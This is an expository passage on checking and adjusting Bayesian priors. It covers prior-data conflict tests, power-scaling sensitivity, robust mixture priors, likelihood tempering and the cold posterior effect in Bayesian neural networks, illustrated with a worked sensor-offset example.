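The prior predictive distribution is the denominator of Bayes' rule, viewed as a distribution over all possible data sets. To sample from it, an analyst draws a parameter value from the prior and simulates data with that value.

Analysts can study such simulations before they have any data. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* describes an iterative process in which the analyst works out what a model implies, compares that with domain knowledge, and refines the model where the two disagree. The normal prior on the log-odds with standard deviation 100 would fail this check immediately, because nearly all the success rates drawn from it are close to 0 or 1.

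The analyst can check a prior by asking whether the observed data look like a typical draw from the prior predictive distribution. George Box proposed this check in 1980, and *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) illustrates it with ten trials that each succeed or fail. The prior for the success rate has mean 0.2 and carries as much information as 20 trials. The analyst adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. Three successes give 0.42, which is no cause for concern. Eight successes give 0.0013, which signals a conflict between the prior and the data. The posterior mean is then 0.4, between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.8, and the posterior alone does not reveal this conflict.

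Box argues that science needs both estimation, which applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the model is true, and criticism, which checks whether the model is tenable. He objects to criticising a model by listing alternatives and computing their posterior probabilities, as some Bayesians prefer, because this can only rank the models on the list. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model that nobody thought of were a thousand times as probable as the other three together, adding it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.001.

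### Testing the prior separately

Box's check tests the prior and the likelihood together, so a failure does not show which is at fault. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) test the likelihood first, and test the prior only if the likelihood passes. The test of the prior uses a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that determines the likelihood up to a constant. For the engineer with the knocked sensor, this is the average of her five readings. Evans and Moshonov prove that, given this summary, the distribution of the rest of the data does not depend on the prior, so the rest of the data cannot reveal a conflict with it.

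Under the engineer's prior, the average of five readings has mean 0 and variance 0.04 + 1/5 = 0.24, so its prior predictive standard deviation is 0.49. The observed average of 2 is 4.1 standard deviations from the mean. An average at least that far from the mean has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under this prior.

If the readings scatter around their average as much as the model expects, Box's check on all five would give a probability of about 1 in 1,100, because it combines the surprising average with four unsurprising pieces of information. The check could also lead us to reject the wrong assumption. Suppose the readings averaged exactly 0 but their squared deviations summed to 20, where the model expects about 4. Box's check would give about 0.001, even though the prior for the offset is good and the noise model is at fault. Evans and Moshonov's test of the prior would show no conflict.

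Their test depends on how the summary is expressed. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this by measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior and checking whether a move that large is surprising under the prior predictive distribution. The two tests agree for the sensor because the width of the posterior is fixed and the move grows with the distance between the average and 0.

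Many Bayesians reject all these checks on principle because they depend on data that could have occurred but did not. Suppose an analyst with a uniform prior on a coin's bias sees one head in 100 tosses. If she had decided on 100 tosses in advance, Evans and Moshonov's test could never detect a conflict. If she had decided to toss until the first head, the same test would give a p-value of 0.01, although her posterior is the same in both cases. Box accepts that only the likelihood should matter for estimation, but argues that this rule does not apply when the model itself is in doubt.

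The test is weak when data are few, so a prior can pass it and still make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the sensor's offset were 0.8 and the five readings averaged 0.8. The average would be only 1.6 prior predictive standard deviations from 0. An average at least that far from 0 has a prior predictive probability of about 0.10, so most analysts would accept the prior. Yet the posterior mean would be 0.13, which is 3.7 posterior standard deviations below the true offset.

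A conflict between the prior and the data can also be harmless. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the posterior with the one from a noninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. In one of their examples, a coin's bias has a beta prior with parameters 5 and 20, and nine of ten tosses come up heads. After these tosses, the most probable bias is 0.39 under this prior and 0.9 under a uniform one, so the conflict matters a great deal. By their formula, the analyst would need 437 tosses to guarantee a difference below 0.05, whatever their results.

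### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis examines how much the conclusions change when the prior changes. Analysts often do this informally, by trying a few alternative priors. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, note that applied studies seldom report the results, and suggest that analysts lack methods that fit easily into their work. They propose raising the prior to a power α close to 1, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if below. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood and compares the effects.

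For a normal prior, power-scaling divides the variance by α. The effect on the sensor is large:

| Change | Posterior mean of the offset |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Prior to the power 2 | 0.18 |
| Prior to the power ½ | 0.57 |
| Likelihood to the power 2 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood to the power ½ | 0.18 |

Strengthening the prior moves the estimate towards 0, and strengthening the likelihood moves it towards 2. Kallioinen and colleagues treat sensitivity to both changes as a sign that the prior and the data conflict. If the posterior is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak relative to the prior. This could happen to a researcher who believes that an event occurs once in 1,000 cases and has observed 100 cases without seeing it.

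The method takes little compute because the analyst does not need to refit the model. Most Bayesian software represents the posterior as a sample of parameter values, and the analyst can reweight each value by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. Kallioinen and colleagues then measure how far the posterior moves, and treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, this means a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. Doubling α for the sensor's prior shifts the posterior mean by 0.8 standard deviations.

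They tested the method on data for predicting body fat from thirteen measurements, with a standard normal prior on every coefficient. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so the same prior was vague for the abdomen coefficient but informative for the wrist coefficient. When they scaled each prior to its measurement, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior's score fell to zero.

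A low sensitivity score is weaker evidence than a high one. Power-scaling cannot shift only the centre of a prior, and it has no effect on a flat prior. In a simulation where the prior and likelihood increasingly conflicted, sensitivity to the likelihood eventually fell because the prior had begun to dominate.

### Does revising the prior use the data twice?

If an analyst rewrites her prior to fit the data and then applies Bayes' rule to the same data, she counts the evidence twice and her posterior will be too narrow.

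In the sensor example, suppose the engineer centres her prior on the average she observes and keeps the standard deviation of 0.2. Her posterior would be as precise as if she had taken 30 readings, when she has taken only five. Over repeated experiments, her 95 per cent intervals would contain the true offset only 58 per cent of the time.

Defenders of checking reply that a check alone does no such thing. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) points out that the information in the model and data splits into parts with different purposes. If T is the sufficient statistic, the joint distribution of θ and y is

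p(θ, y) = p(y | T) × p(T) × p(θ | T).

The analyst uses the first factor to test the likelihood, the second to test the prior and the third for inference about θ. This separation is a good argument for checking the prior against the data, but it does not extend to changing the prior in response to the result, because T then affects both the choice of prior and the update.

One response is to limit how the prior can change. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) describes a hierarchy of increasingly weak priors, which the analyst sets up without using the observed data. If the first prior conflicts with the data, she moves up the hierarchy until the conflict disappears. In a simple version, the engineer switches to a flat prior whenever the test gives a probability below 0.05. If the true offset is 2, her 95 per cent intervals then contain it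 95 per cent of the time, whereas the original prior's intervals almost never do. The rule works much less well when the prior is only moderately wrong. If the true offset is 0.8, the intervals contain it only about a third of the time, because the test usually misses the conflict.

A flat or very wide prior also causes problems in hypothesis testing. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns, following Evans, that widening the prior to avoid a conflict with the data biases the analysis. Suppose five readings average 0.9, two standard errors from 0, and the engineer tests whether the offset is exactly 0. If her alternative is a normal prior with standard deviation 100, the data are about 30 times as probable under an offset of 0 as under the alternative, because the alternative puts most of its probability on values far from 0.9.

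Evans and Moshonov think that changing the prior in some simple way to remove a conflict is hard to justify scientifically, and they prefer to collect more data where possible. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against tuning priors until the warnings stop. They changed the wrist prior because it was unintentionally informative, and say that a prior based on real knowledge might have to stay.

### Priors that give way

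An analyst can avoid the charge by choosing, in advance, a prior whose influence on the posterior weakens when it conflicts with the data. The adjustment then follows from Bayes' rule.

One method is to give the prior heavy tails. The posterior's peak lies where the pull of the data, n(ȳ − θ) for noise variance 1, balances the pull of the prior, which is the slope of its log density. For the engineer's normal prior, this pull is 25θ, so it grows without limit as θ moves away from 0. For a Cauchy prior with scale 0.2, it is 2θ/(0.04 + θ²), which reaches a maximum of 5 at θ = 0.2 and then declines. At θ = 2, the pull is 50 for the normal prior and about 1 for the Cauchy prior. Switching to the Cauchy prior moves the posterior's peak from 0.33 to 1.78.

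Philip Dawid studied this behaviour in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan developed it further. If the likelihood's tails are heavier than the prior's, the posterior stays with the prior and treats the data as outliers. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that one of the conflicting sources eventually stops affecting the posterior as the conflict grows. They add that the theory is far from covering models as complex as those in routine use. Gagnon (2021) studies the approach in regression, where a conflict can arise separately for each coefficient.

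A second method is to mix two priors. The engineer could give 90 per cent of her prior probability to the data sheet's distribution, normal(0, 0.2²), and 10 per cent to normal(0, 2²), to allow for damaged or faulty sensors. Bayes' rule updates each component separately and then reweights them by how well each predicted the data. The narrow component predicts an average with standard deviation 0.49 and the wide one an average with standard deviation 2.05. At the observed average of 2, their densities are 0.000196 and 0.121, so the weight on the wide component becomes

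(0.1 × 0.121) / (0.1 × 0.121 + 0.9 × 0.000196) = 0.986.

That component's posterior has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The whole posterior has a mean of 1.88 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.90 to 2.76, which contains the true offset. The original prior gave an interval from −0.02 to 0.69.

The mixture does less well when the conflict is moderate:

| Average of five readings | Weight on the wide component | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, original prior |
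|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 1.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 2.86 | 0.50 |

An average of 1 is five prior standard deviations from 0, but the mixture still puts most of its weight on the data-sheet component, because it is hard to tell from five readings whether the offset is large or is small with unlucky noise. With a single reading of 2, the weight on the wide component would be only 19 per cent. At an average of 1.5 the posterior has two peaks, one near 0.25 and one near 1.43, and its mean lies between them, where neither component has much density.

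The result also depends on details that are hard to judge. If the engineer had given the wide component 0.1 per cent of the prior probability instead of 10 per cent, it would have 38 per cent after the data. Making the component vaguer doesn't help, because it then gives less probability to averages near 2 and the posterior moves back towards the narrow component. With the original 10 per cent, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 200 lowers the wide component's final weight to 53 per cent, and raising it to 2,000 lowers the weight to 10 per cent.

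Medical statisticians use such mixtures in trials with few patients. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) builds a prior from earlier trials and adds a vague component in case the new trial differs. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* uses the method in a planned trial for progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. The prior for the placebo group gives 50 per cent weight to information from an earlier trial and 50 per cent to a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 10 on the scale that doctors use to rate the disease.

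That 50 per cent is partly a judgement about the patients and partly a way to limit false positives, meaning false claims that a drug works. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that a strict subjectivist would read the weight as a belief about which component is right, but that statisticians often choose it to control the false positive rate. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* reports Cuffe's finding that, if a trial must control false positives even when the old and new data conflict, borrowing old data may not increase its power to detect a working drug and can reduce it.

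### Learning the prior from other groups

When analysts have data on several similar groups, they can estimate the prior instead of choosing it. A hierarchical model treats the groups' parameters as draws from a common distribution and puts a further prior, called a hyperprior, on that distribution's mean and variance.

Suppose the engineer takes five readings from each of several sensors, and assumes that their offsets are normal with an unknown mean and variance τ². The sensors' averages then have variance τ² + 0.2. If their sample variance is 0.5, she estimates τ² as 0.3, so the learned prior carries as much weight as 3.3 readings per sensor. With 100 sensors, a 95 per cent confidence interval for τ² runs from 0.19 to 0.47, which makes the prior equivalent to between 2 and 5 readings. With three sensors, the interval runs from 0 to about 20, so the prior could be equivalent to a twentieth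 of a reading or could force all three offsets to be equal. The hyperprior then largely decides the answer, and the analyst faces the original problem again in choosing it.

Empirical Bayes methods skip the hyperprior, estimate τ² from the data and treat the estimate as known, so they use the data twice by design. This does little harm when there are many groups but can mislead when there are few. If the true τ² is 0.2 and the engineer has three sensors, the sample variance of their averages will fall below 0.2 in 39 per cent of experiments. Her estimate of τ² will then be 0, and she will conclude that the sensors all have the same offset, although the true offsets vary with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

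Machine learning researchers use the same idea when they learn a prior from related tasks, for example by training a model on a large data set and centring the prior for a small one on the result. This can supply information that no expert could write down. The quality of the prior depends on how closely the new task resembles the earlier ones and on how many earlier tasks there are, because even a very large data set from one task gives very little information about how tasks differ.

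Hierarchical models also assume a particular kind of similarity. Box notes that it may make sense to treat the infestation levels of different wheat varieties as random draws from a common population, but that the yields of successive batches of a chemical are more likely to form a series in which neighbours resemble each other. Learning from other sensors would not have helped the engineer either. The data sheet's standard deviation of 0.2 presumably came from many undamaged sensors, so a normal hierarchical model fitted to those sensors would have given her the same bad prior. She needed a heavy-tailed population distribution, or a record of which sensors had been dropped.

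### When the parameters have no meaning

The engineer could improve her prior because she knows what an offset is. Nobody knows what an individual weight in a neural network should be, and its value means little without the other weights, so an analyst who finds a conflict has no obvious way to decide which part of the prior to change.

Checks can still test a prior's overall strength. Linear regression with a normal prior centred on zero is ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay. Box applied his predictive check to a 1970 ridge analysis in which Hoerl and Kennard chose a penalty of 0.25 for a problem with ten coefficients. The check gave a probability below 0.01, so the data conflicted with the prior implied by that penalty.

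Some diagnostics that reweight posterior samples become unreliable as the number of parameters grows. If a million parameters have standard normal priors and the posterior stays close to the prior in most directions, raising the prior to the power 1.01 gives the samples' log importance weights a standard deviation of about 7. A sample one standard deviation above the average would get over a thousand times the weight of an average one, so a few samples would determine the result. For complex models, Kallioinen and colleagues recommend studying how predictions, rather than individual parameters, respond to the prior.

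Simulated predictions can also expose a bad prior on weights. Consider a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units whose outputs have an average square of one half. If the weights of the final layer have standard normal priors, the network's log-odds for any given input have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½), or about 22. Before any training, 84 per cent of networks drawn from this prior therefore give that input a probability below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. Each weight's prior looks harmless, so the analyst sees the problem only by looking at the outputs. Dividing the prior variance of the final weights by 1,000 fixes this.

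Function-space priors start from the outputs. The analyst describes which functions are plausible, usually with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A common choice has mean zero and covariance

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s sets how far the function typically strays from zero and ℓ sets how quickly it changes. If the sensor's offset varied with temperature, the engineer might set ℓ to 10 degrees. The offsets at two temperatures 5 degrees apart would then have a correlation of 0.88, and those 30 degrees apart a correlation of 0.01. An engineer can have an opinion about these numbers.

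To use such a prior with a network, the analyst can adjust the prior on the weights until the functions it generates resemble draws from the Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the functions generated by a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights approach a Gaussian process as the network grows wider, provided the variance of the final weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. Alternatively, the analyst can drop the prior on the weights and penalise the network's distribution over functions for departing from the Gaussian process.

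Both approaches involve approximations. A network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of the functions that a typical Gaussian process allows, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's distribution to the process is infinite. Analysts therefore compare the two at a limited number of inputs, and the choice of those inputs becomes part of the prior.

A prior on functions can also be wrong in ways that a small sample won't reveal. If the sensor's offset jumps at 40 degrees and all five readings come from cooler temperatures, the smooth Gaussian process fits them well and passes every check on the data, but its forecast above 40 degrees comes almost entirely from the prior.

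## Tempering the likelihood or the posterior

An analyst who cannot write down a better prior can keep the one she has and change how much it counts. She does this by raising one or both factors in Bayes' rule to a power, as in power-scaling, but now to change the answer and not just to test it:

posterior ∝ p(θ)ᵃ × p(y | θ)ʷ.

Ordinary Bayes has a = w = 1. Researchers use "tempering" for several other settings of these powers. Likelihood tempering changes only w. Weakening the prior sets a below 1 and leaves w at 1. Cooling the whole posterior sets both powers to 1/T, with a temperature T below 1.

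The terminology is also confusing. Statisticians use the terms power, fractional or tempered posteriors, and often call w the learning rate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, call w the temperature, so a high temperature in their paper corresponds to a cold posterior in the neural network literature.

### What each operation does to the sensor

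The engineer's prior for the offset has mean 0 and precision 25, and her five readings average 2 with noise variance 1. With the two powers, her posterior has

mean = 10w / (25a + 5w) and precision = 25a + 5w.

The mean depends only on the ratio of w to a, but the precision grows with both.

| Operation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance to the true offset, in posterior standard deviations | New readings inside the 95% predictive interval |
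|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = w = 1) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 9.1 | 63% |
| Likelihood to the power 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 83% |
| Likelihood to the power 20 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 93% |
| Prior to the power 1/25 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 1/5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 62% |

Tempering the likelihood both moves the estimate towards the truth and narrows the posterior. The posteriors for w = 5 and w = 20 are those she would have after 25 and 100 readings averaging 2, but she has only five. Over repeated experiments with a true offset of 2, her 95 per cent intervals at w = 20 would contain it 21 per cent of the time. No value of w raises that figure above about 23 per cent, because the posterior stays too close to 0 when w is small and is too narrow when w is large.

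Raising the prior to the power 1/25 increases its standard deviation from 0.2 to 1, and the intervals then contain the true offset 89 per cent of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power 25 instead gives the same posterior mean of 1.67, because the ratio of the powers is the same, but a posterior standard deviation only a fifth as large. In general, raising the likelihood to the power w is equivalent to raising the prior to the power 1/w and then cooling the resulting posterior to T = 1/w. With w = 25, the first step reduces the prior's influence, but the second makes the posterior narrower than five readings justify.

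Cooling on its own strengthens the prior and the likelihood equally, so it does not reduce the prior's influence. The most probable value stays the same and the posterior tightens around it, which makes the engineer more confident in a wrong answer.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that cooling and likelihood tempering can be equivalent in practice. With a normal prior, cooling to T is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/T and multiplying the prior variance by T. If the engineer had started with a prior variance of 0.2 and cooled to T = 1/5, she would have reached 1.00 ± 0.14, the same posterior as with her actual prior and w = 5. An analyst who tries many prior variances and temperatures will therefore find the same best model with either method.

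Weakening the prior works well here only because the prior is wrong. If the sensor were undamaged and its offset were 0, raising the prior to the power 1/25 would increase the typical error of the posterior mean from 0.07 to 0.37. The analyst also has to choose the power, since the formula does not determine it. None of these operations can fix a prior that gives the true value zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

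### Weighting the KL term

Machine learning researchers usually meet likelihood tempering in another form. Variational inference chooses a distribution q by minimising the sum of a term for the fit to the data and a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ)], where E_q is the average over q. Many researchers multiply it by a weight λ:

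E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + λ KL(q ‖ p).

Dividing the whole expression by λ does not change which q minimises it. Collecting the logarithms then gives

E_q[log q(θ) − log( p(θ) p(y | θ)^(1/λ) )] = KL(q ‖ p_w) − log Z,

where p_w is the posterior with the likelihood raised to the power w = 1/λ, and Z is the constant that makes p_w add up to one. Z does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p_w, so the tempered posterior is the minimiser. Knoblauch and colleagues prove the result for any loss function in place of the negative log likelihood. If q must come from a restricted family, the minimiser is the member of the family closest to p_w in this divergence.

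A weight of λ therefore counts every observation 1/λ times. With λ = 0.2, the engineer's five readings count as 25. If q is normal with mean m and variance s², her objective is, apart from a constant,

(5/2)[(m − 2)² + s²] + (λ/2)[25m² + 25s² − log s²].

The term 25m² pulls the mean towards 0. The term −log s² keeps the posterior from collapsing, because it rises without limit as s² shrinks to 0. Since λ multiplies both, lowering λ to reduce the prior's pull also weakens the only term that keeps the posterior wide. At λ = 0.2 the minimum is at m = 1 and s² = 1/50, as in the table. At λ = 0 the posterior collapses to a single point at 2.

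Knoblauch and colleagues report that several research groups reduce the weight on the KL term in Bayesian neural networks in response to poor priors and small samples. This reduces the prior's influence by overstating the evidence, so the resulting spread over the network's weights is a poor measure of how uncertain they are.

### The case for w below 1

Most of the statistical literature instead recommends w below 1. According to Jewson, researchers have mainly studied this range, to protect against overconfidence when the likelihood is wrong.

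In the earlier example, the prior is nearly flat and the model sets the noise variance to 1 when it is actually 4, so each reading carries only a quarter of the information the model assumes. The ideal w is the assumed noise variance divided by the true one, which is 1/4 here. With this w, her posterior standard deviation doubles and matches the actual sampling variation, and the coverage of her 95 per cent intervals rises from 67 to 95 per cent. Wu and Martin (2020) use this case as the introductory example in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*.

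A wrong likelihood can also damage the estimate itself. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which half the points have inputs spread between −1 and 1 and outputs that are noise around zero, and the other half lie at exactly (0, 0). The best prediction is zero everywhere. The analyst considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input. The points at (0, 0) fit the best prediction exactly, but they have no noise, so they violate that assumption.

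Given 100 points, the ordinary posterior overfits and predicts badly. With more data, it favours increasingly complex models. The posterior with w of about 0.4 predicts well. Ordinary Bayes also does well if the analyst drops the points at (0, 0), because the model is then correct. Grünwald and van Ommen note that ordinary Bayes is fine for an analyst who cares only about the log score, since the failure is in squared error. They leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

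There is also an argument for w below 1 when the likelihood is right. Wu and Martin recount Walker and Hjort's result that, for any w below 1, the posterior converges to the truth as long as the prior puts enough probability near it. Ordinary Bayes needs a further condition on the rest of the prior because, according to Walker and colleagues, the ordinary posterior can track the data too closely, which a fractional power prevents. This result is relevant to the models with infinitely many parameters discussed earlier, where some priors prevent the posterior from converging to the truth.

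All this advice assumes that the analyst can safely rely on the prior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation, the prior gave substantial probability to the simplest model, which contained the best prediction, so giving the prior more weight helped. But the engineer's prior is far from the truth. With w = 0.2, her five readings count as one, and her posterior is 0.08 ± 0.20. The true offset is 9.8 standard deviations from the posterior mean, compared with 9.1 under ordinary Bayes.

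Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors make this problem permanent. Because the model is only approximately right, their method conditions on the data falling near the observed values rather than exactly matching them. In practice this means setting w = α/(α + n) for a fixed number α. The n observations then count as αn/(α + n), which never exceeds α. If the engineer sets α = 100, a prior worth 25 readings keeps at least a fifth of the weight however many readings she takes, and her estimate never rises above 1.6.

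If the noise variance is really 4 and the prior is also wrong, setting w = 1/4 corrects the likelihood but moves the engineer's estimate down to 0.10. Raising w would reduce the prior's influence but overstate the information in the readings even more. Raising the prior and the likelihood to separate powers can address both faults. With the prior to the power 1/25 and the likelihood to the power 1/4, her posterior is 1.11 ± 0.67, and the true offset is 1.3 standard deviations from the posterior mean.

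A single w is a crude correction even when only the likelihood is wrong. Jewson notes that one learning rate cannot in general make the uncertainty match the sampling variation for every parameter. If an engineer understates the noise of only one of two sensors modelled together, that sensor needs w = 1/4 and the other needs w = 1.

### Choosing w from the data

The ideal w depends on the unknown true process, so the analyst has to estimate w. Wu and Martin compared four methods for doing so.

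Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries candidate values of w between 0 and 1. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and recording the log loss on the next one, averaged over that posterior. It chooses the w with the smallest total loss.

Holmes and Walker measure the information in an observation by how far it moves the posterior from the prior, and choose w so that the average movement equals what ordinary Bayes would produce if the model were true. Lyddon and colleagues choose w so that the posterior's spread matches that of a bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly reweights the data at random and refits the model. To calibrate coverage directly, Syring and Martin draw many new data sets from the observed one with replacement, and adjust w until 95 per cent of the resulting credible regions contain the estimate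 from the original data.

Wu and Martin tested these methods on a linear regression with four coefficients, where the noise depends on one of the inputs although the model assumes it is constant. In the most severe version, the noise standard deviation is 0.01 for the lowest 5 per cent of that input's values, 1 for the highest 5 per cent and 0.1 in between. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting, with a nominal coverage of 95 per cent.

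| Method | Average w, 100 observations | Coverage | Average w, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin (coverage) | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker (information) | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues (bootstrap) | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Syring and Martin's method does best, as expected, since it is designed to achieve coverage, though Wu and Martin say that nobody has formally proved that it works. It also takes a lot of computation. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection*, a 2024 paper on choosing w by comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the observed data, notes that Syring and Martin's method needs many model fits for every candidate w.

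 *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* also describes the choice of w as a subject of ongoing research.

Every method failed in a second experiment, in which Wu and Martin fitted a logistic regression of the wrong shape to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice. In the most severe case, coverage fell from about 74 per cent with 100 observations to between 23 and 29 per cent with 400. The wrong likelihood had moved the centre of the posterior, and changing the posterior's width could not correct that.

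The gains can also be small when the misspecification is milder. *General Seemingly Unrelated Local Projections* (2024) simulates data sets of 250 observations, of the kind macroeconomists use to trace how an economy responds to a shock. The power posterior generally improved coverage only slightly under misspecification, and powers below 0.85 made coverage worse when the model was adequate.

None of these studies resembles the engineer's problem. The smallest data sets in Wu and Martin's comparison have 25 observations per coefficient, and the mean squared error in their linear regression is the same for all four methods. The prior had little influence on the centre of the posterior in that regression, so changing w altered only the posterior's width.

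With five readings, the estimate of w is very uncertain. For a normal model with known noise variance, the method of Lyddon and colleagues sets w to the assumed variance divided by the average squared deviation of the readings from their mean. If the engineer's likelihood is right, so that the ideal w is 1, the middle 90 per cent of estimates across repeated experiments run from 0.53 to 7.0, with a median of 1.5. Information matching can temper too little. If the true noise variance is 4 and the readings scatter accordingly, it gives w = 0.79, when the correct value is 0.25.

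A more basic difficulty is that these methods are designed to detect faults in the likelihood. If the engineer's likelihood is correct, only her prior is wrong, and her readings all lie close to 2, SafeBayes would set w = 1, the top of its range, because every increase in w brings the posterior closer to the next reading. Information matching would also give a value near 1. The coverage method may do harm. If the readings scatter as the model predicts, no value of w brings coverage near 95 per cent, and the algorithm lowers w whenever coverage is too low, so each step would move the posterior closer to the bad prior.

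Another option is to treat w as an unknown and learn it by Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of this and found that it did not regularise nearly enough under misspecification. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) revisits the idea.

### Choosing w for the sake of forecasts

McLatchie and colleagues show that forecast quality gives little basis for choosing w when the sample is moderate or large, because different values give similar forecasts. They prove that as data accumulate, the forecasts for all values of w in any fixed positive range approach the forecast from the single best-fitting parameter value. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate but doesn't require the likelihood to be correct. In simulations with normal data, they varied w from 0.01 to 100, and forecast quality barely changed over much of that range.

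As with the engineer's forecasts, the noise in the next observation matters far more than the width of the posterior. Tempering therefore cannot repair miscalibration caused by a wrong likelihood, since even the best-fitting parameter value gives miscalibrated forecasts.

In small samples, w matters, and the best value depends on the prior. McLatchie and colleagues show that with a flat prior and a correct normal model, the expected log score is best at w = 1. With an informative prior centred on the truth and few observations, values well below 1 give better forecasts than ordinary Bayes.

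For the engineer's misplaced prior, the calculation gives the opposite result. Her forecasts have the best expected log score when w is about 100. Her posterior is then 1.90 ± 0.04, but over repeated experiments the posterior mean typically misses the true offset by 0.44, ten times the stated standard deviation, and her 95 per cent intervals would contain the offset only 16 per cent of the time. If she instead raises the prior to the power 1/25, her intervals have 89 per cent coverage and her expected log score is 0.11 worse than that of the true distribution, compared with 0.10 worse at w = 100 and 1.35 worse for ordinary Bayes. Choosing by forecast score alone would therefore narrowly favour w = 100, despite its much lower coverage.

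The engineer could not find w = 100 without knowing the true offset, and estimating w from five readings is unreliable. The usual method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each observation from all the others and chooses the w with the best average log score. McLatchie and colleagues applied it to 1,000 simulated data sets from a normal model. When the sample was small, the method mostly chose either w = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite w, which ignores the prior and all uncertainty about the parameter.

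An infinite w is dangerous when data are few. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time will still land tails every time in 2.7 per cent of three-toss experiments. After three tails, ordinary Bayes with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.2 on the next toss. With w = 100 the probability is 0.003, and with an infinite w it is zero, so the score is infinitely bad as soon as a head appears.

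McLatchie and colleagues connect their result to the cold posterior effect, the finding that some Bayesian neural networks predict better at a temperature T below 1. But they say that neural networks never meet the assumptions of their proof, because the data cannot identify a single setting of the weights. Experiments on networks are needed to determine whether tempering matters for their forecasts and whether the prior is the reason.

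## Evidence from Bayesian neural networks

Nobody has beliefs about the individual weights of a network, so researchers judge the usual normal prior by the outputs it implies and the quality of the resulting forecasts.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew sets of weights from a standard normal prior for ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. They ran these untrained networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes. A typical network gave most of its probability to the same few classes, whatever the photograph. Under this prior, then, it is nearly certain that the right classifier gives almost the same answer to every image, which nobody believes. An analyst who checked only the average over 100 networks would think the prior expressed ignorance, because different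 networks preferred different classes and the average was close to uniform.

Fifty thousand photographs might be enough to correct such a prior, as thousands of readings eventually corrected the engineer's, so Wenzel and colleagues also tested the posterior.

### The cold posterior effect

They sampled from the posterior with stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit small batches of examples, as ordinary training does, but adds random noise so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at a peak.

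At T = 1, which is ordinary Bayes, the averaged forecast of the sampled networks on CIFAR-10 was worse than the forecast of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and NLL improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10, and the averaged forecast still beat the single network at T = 1/10,000. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, a text network did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named the improvement below T = 1 the cold posterior effect.

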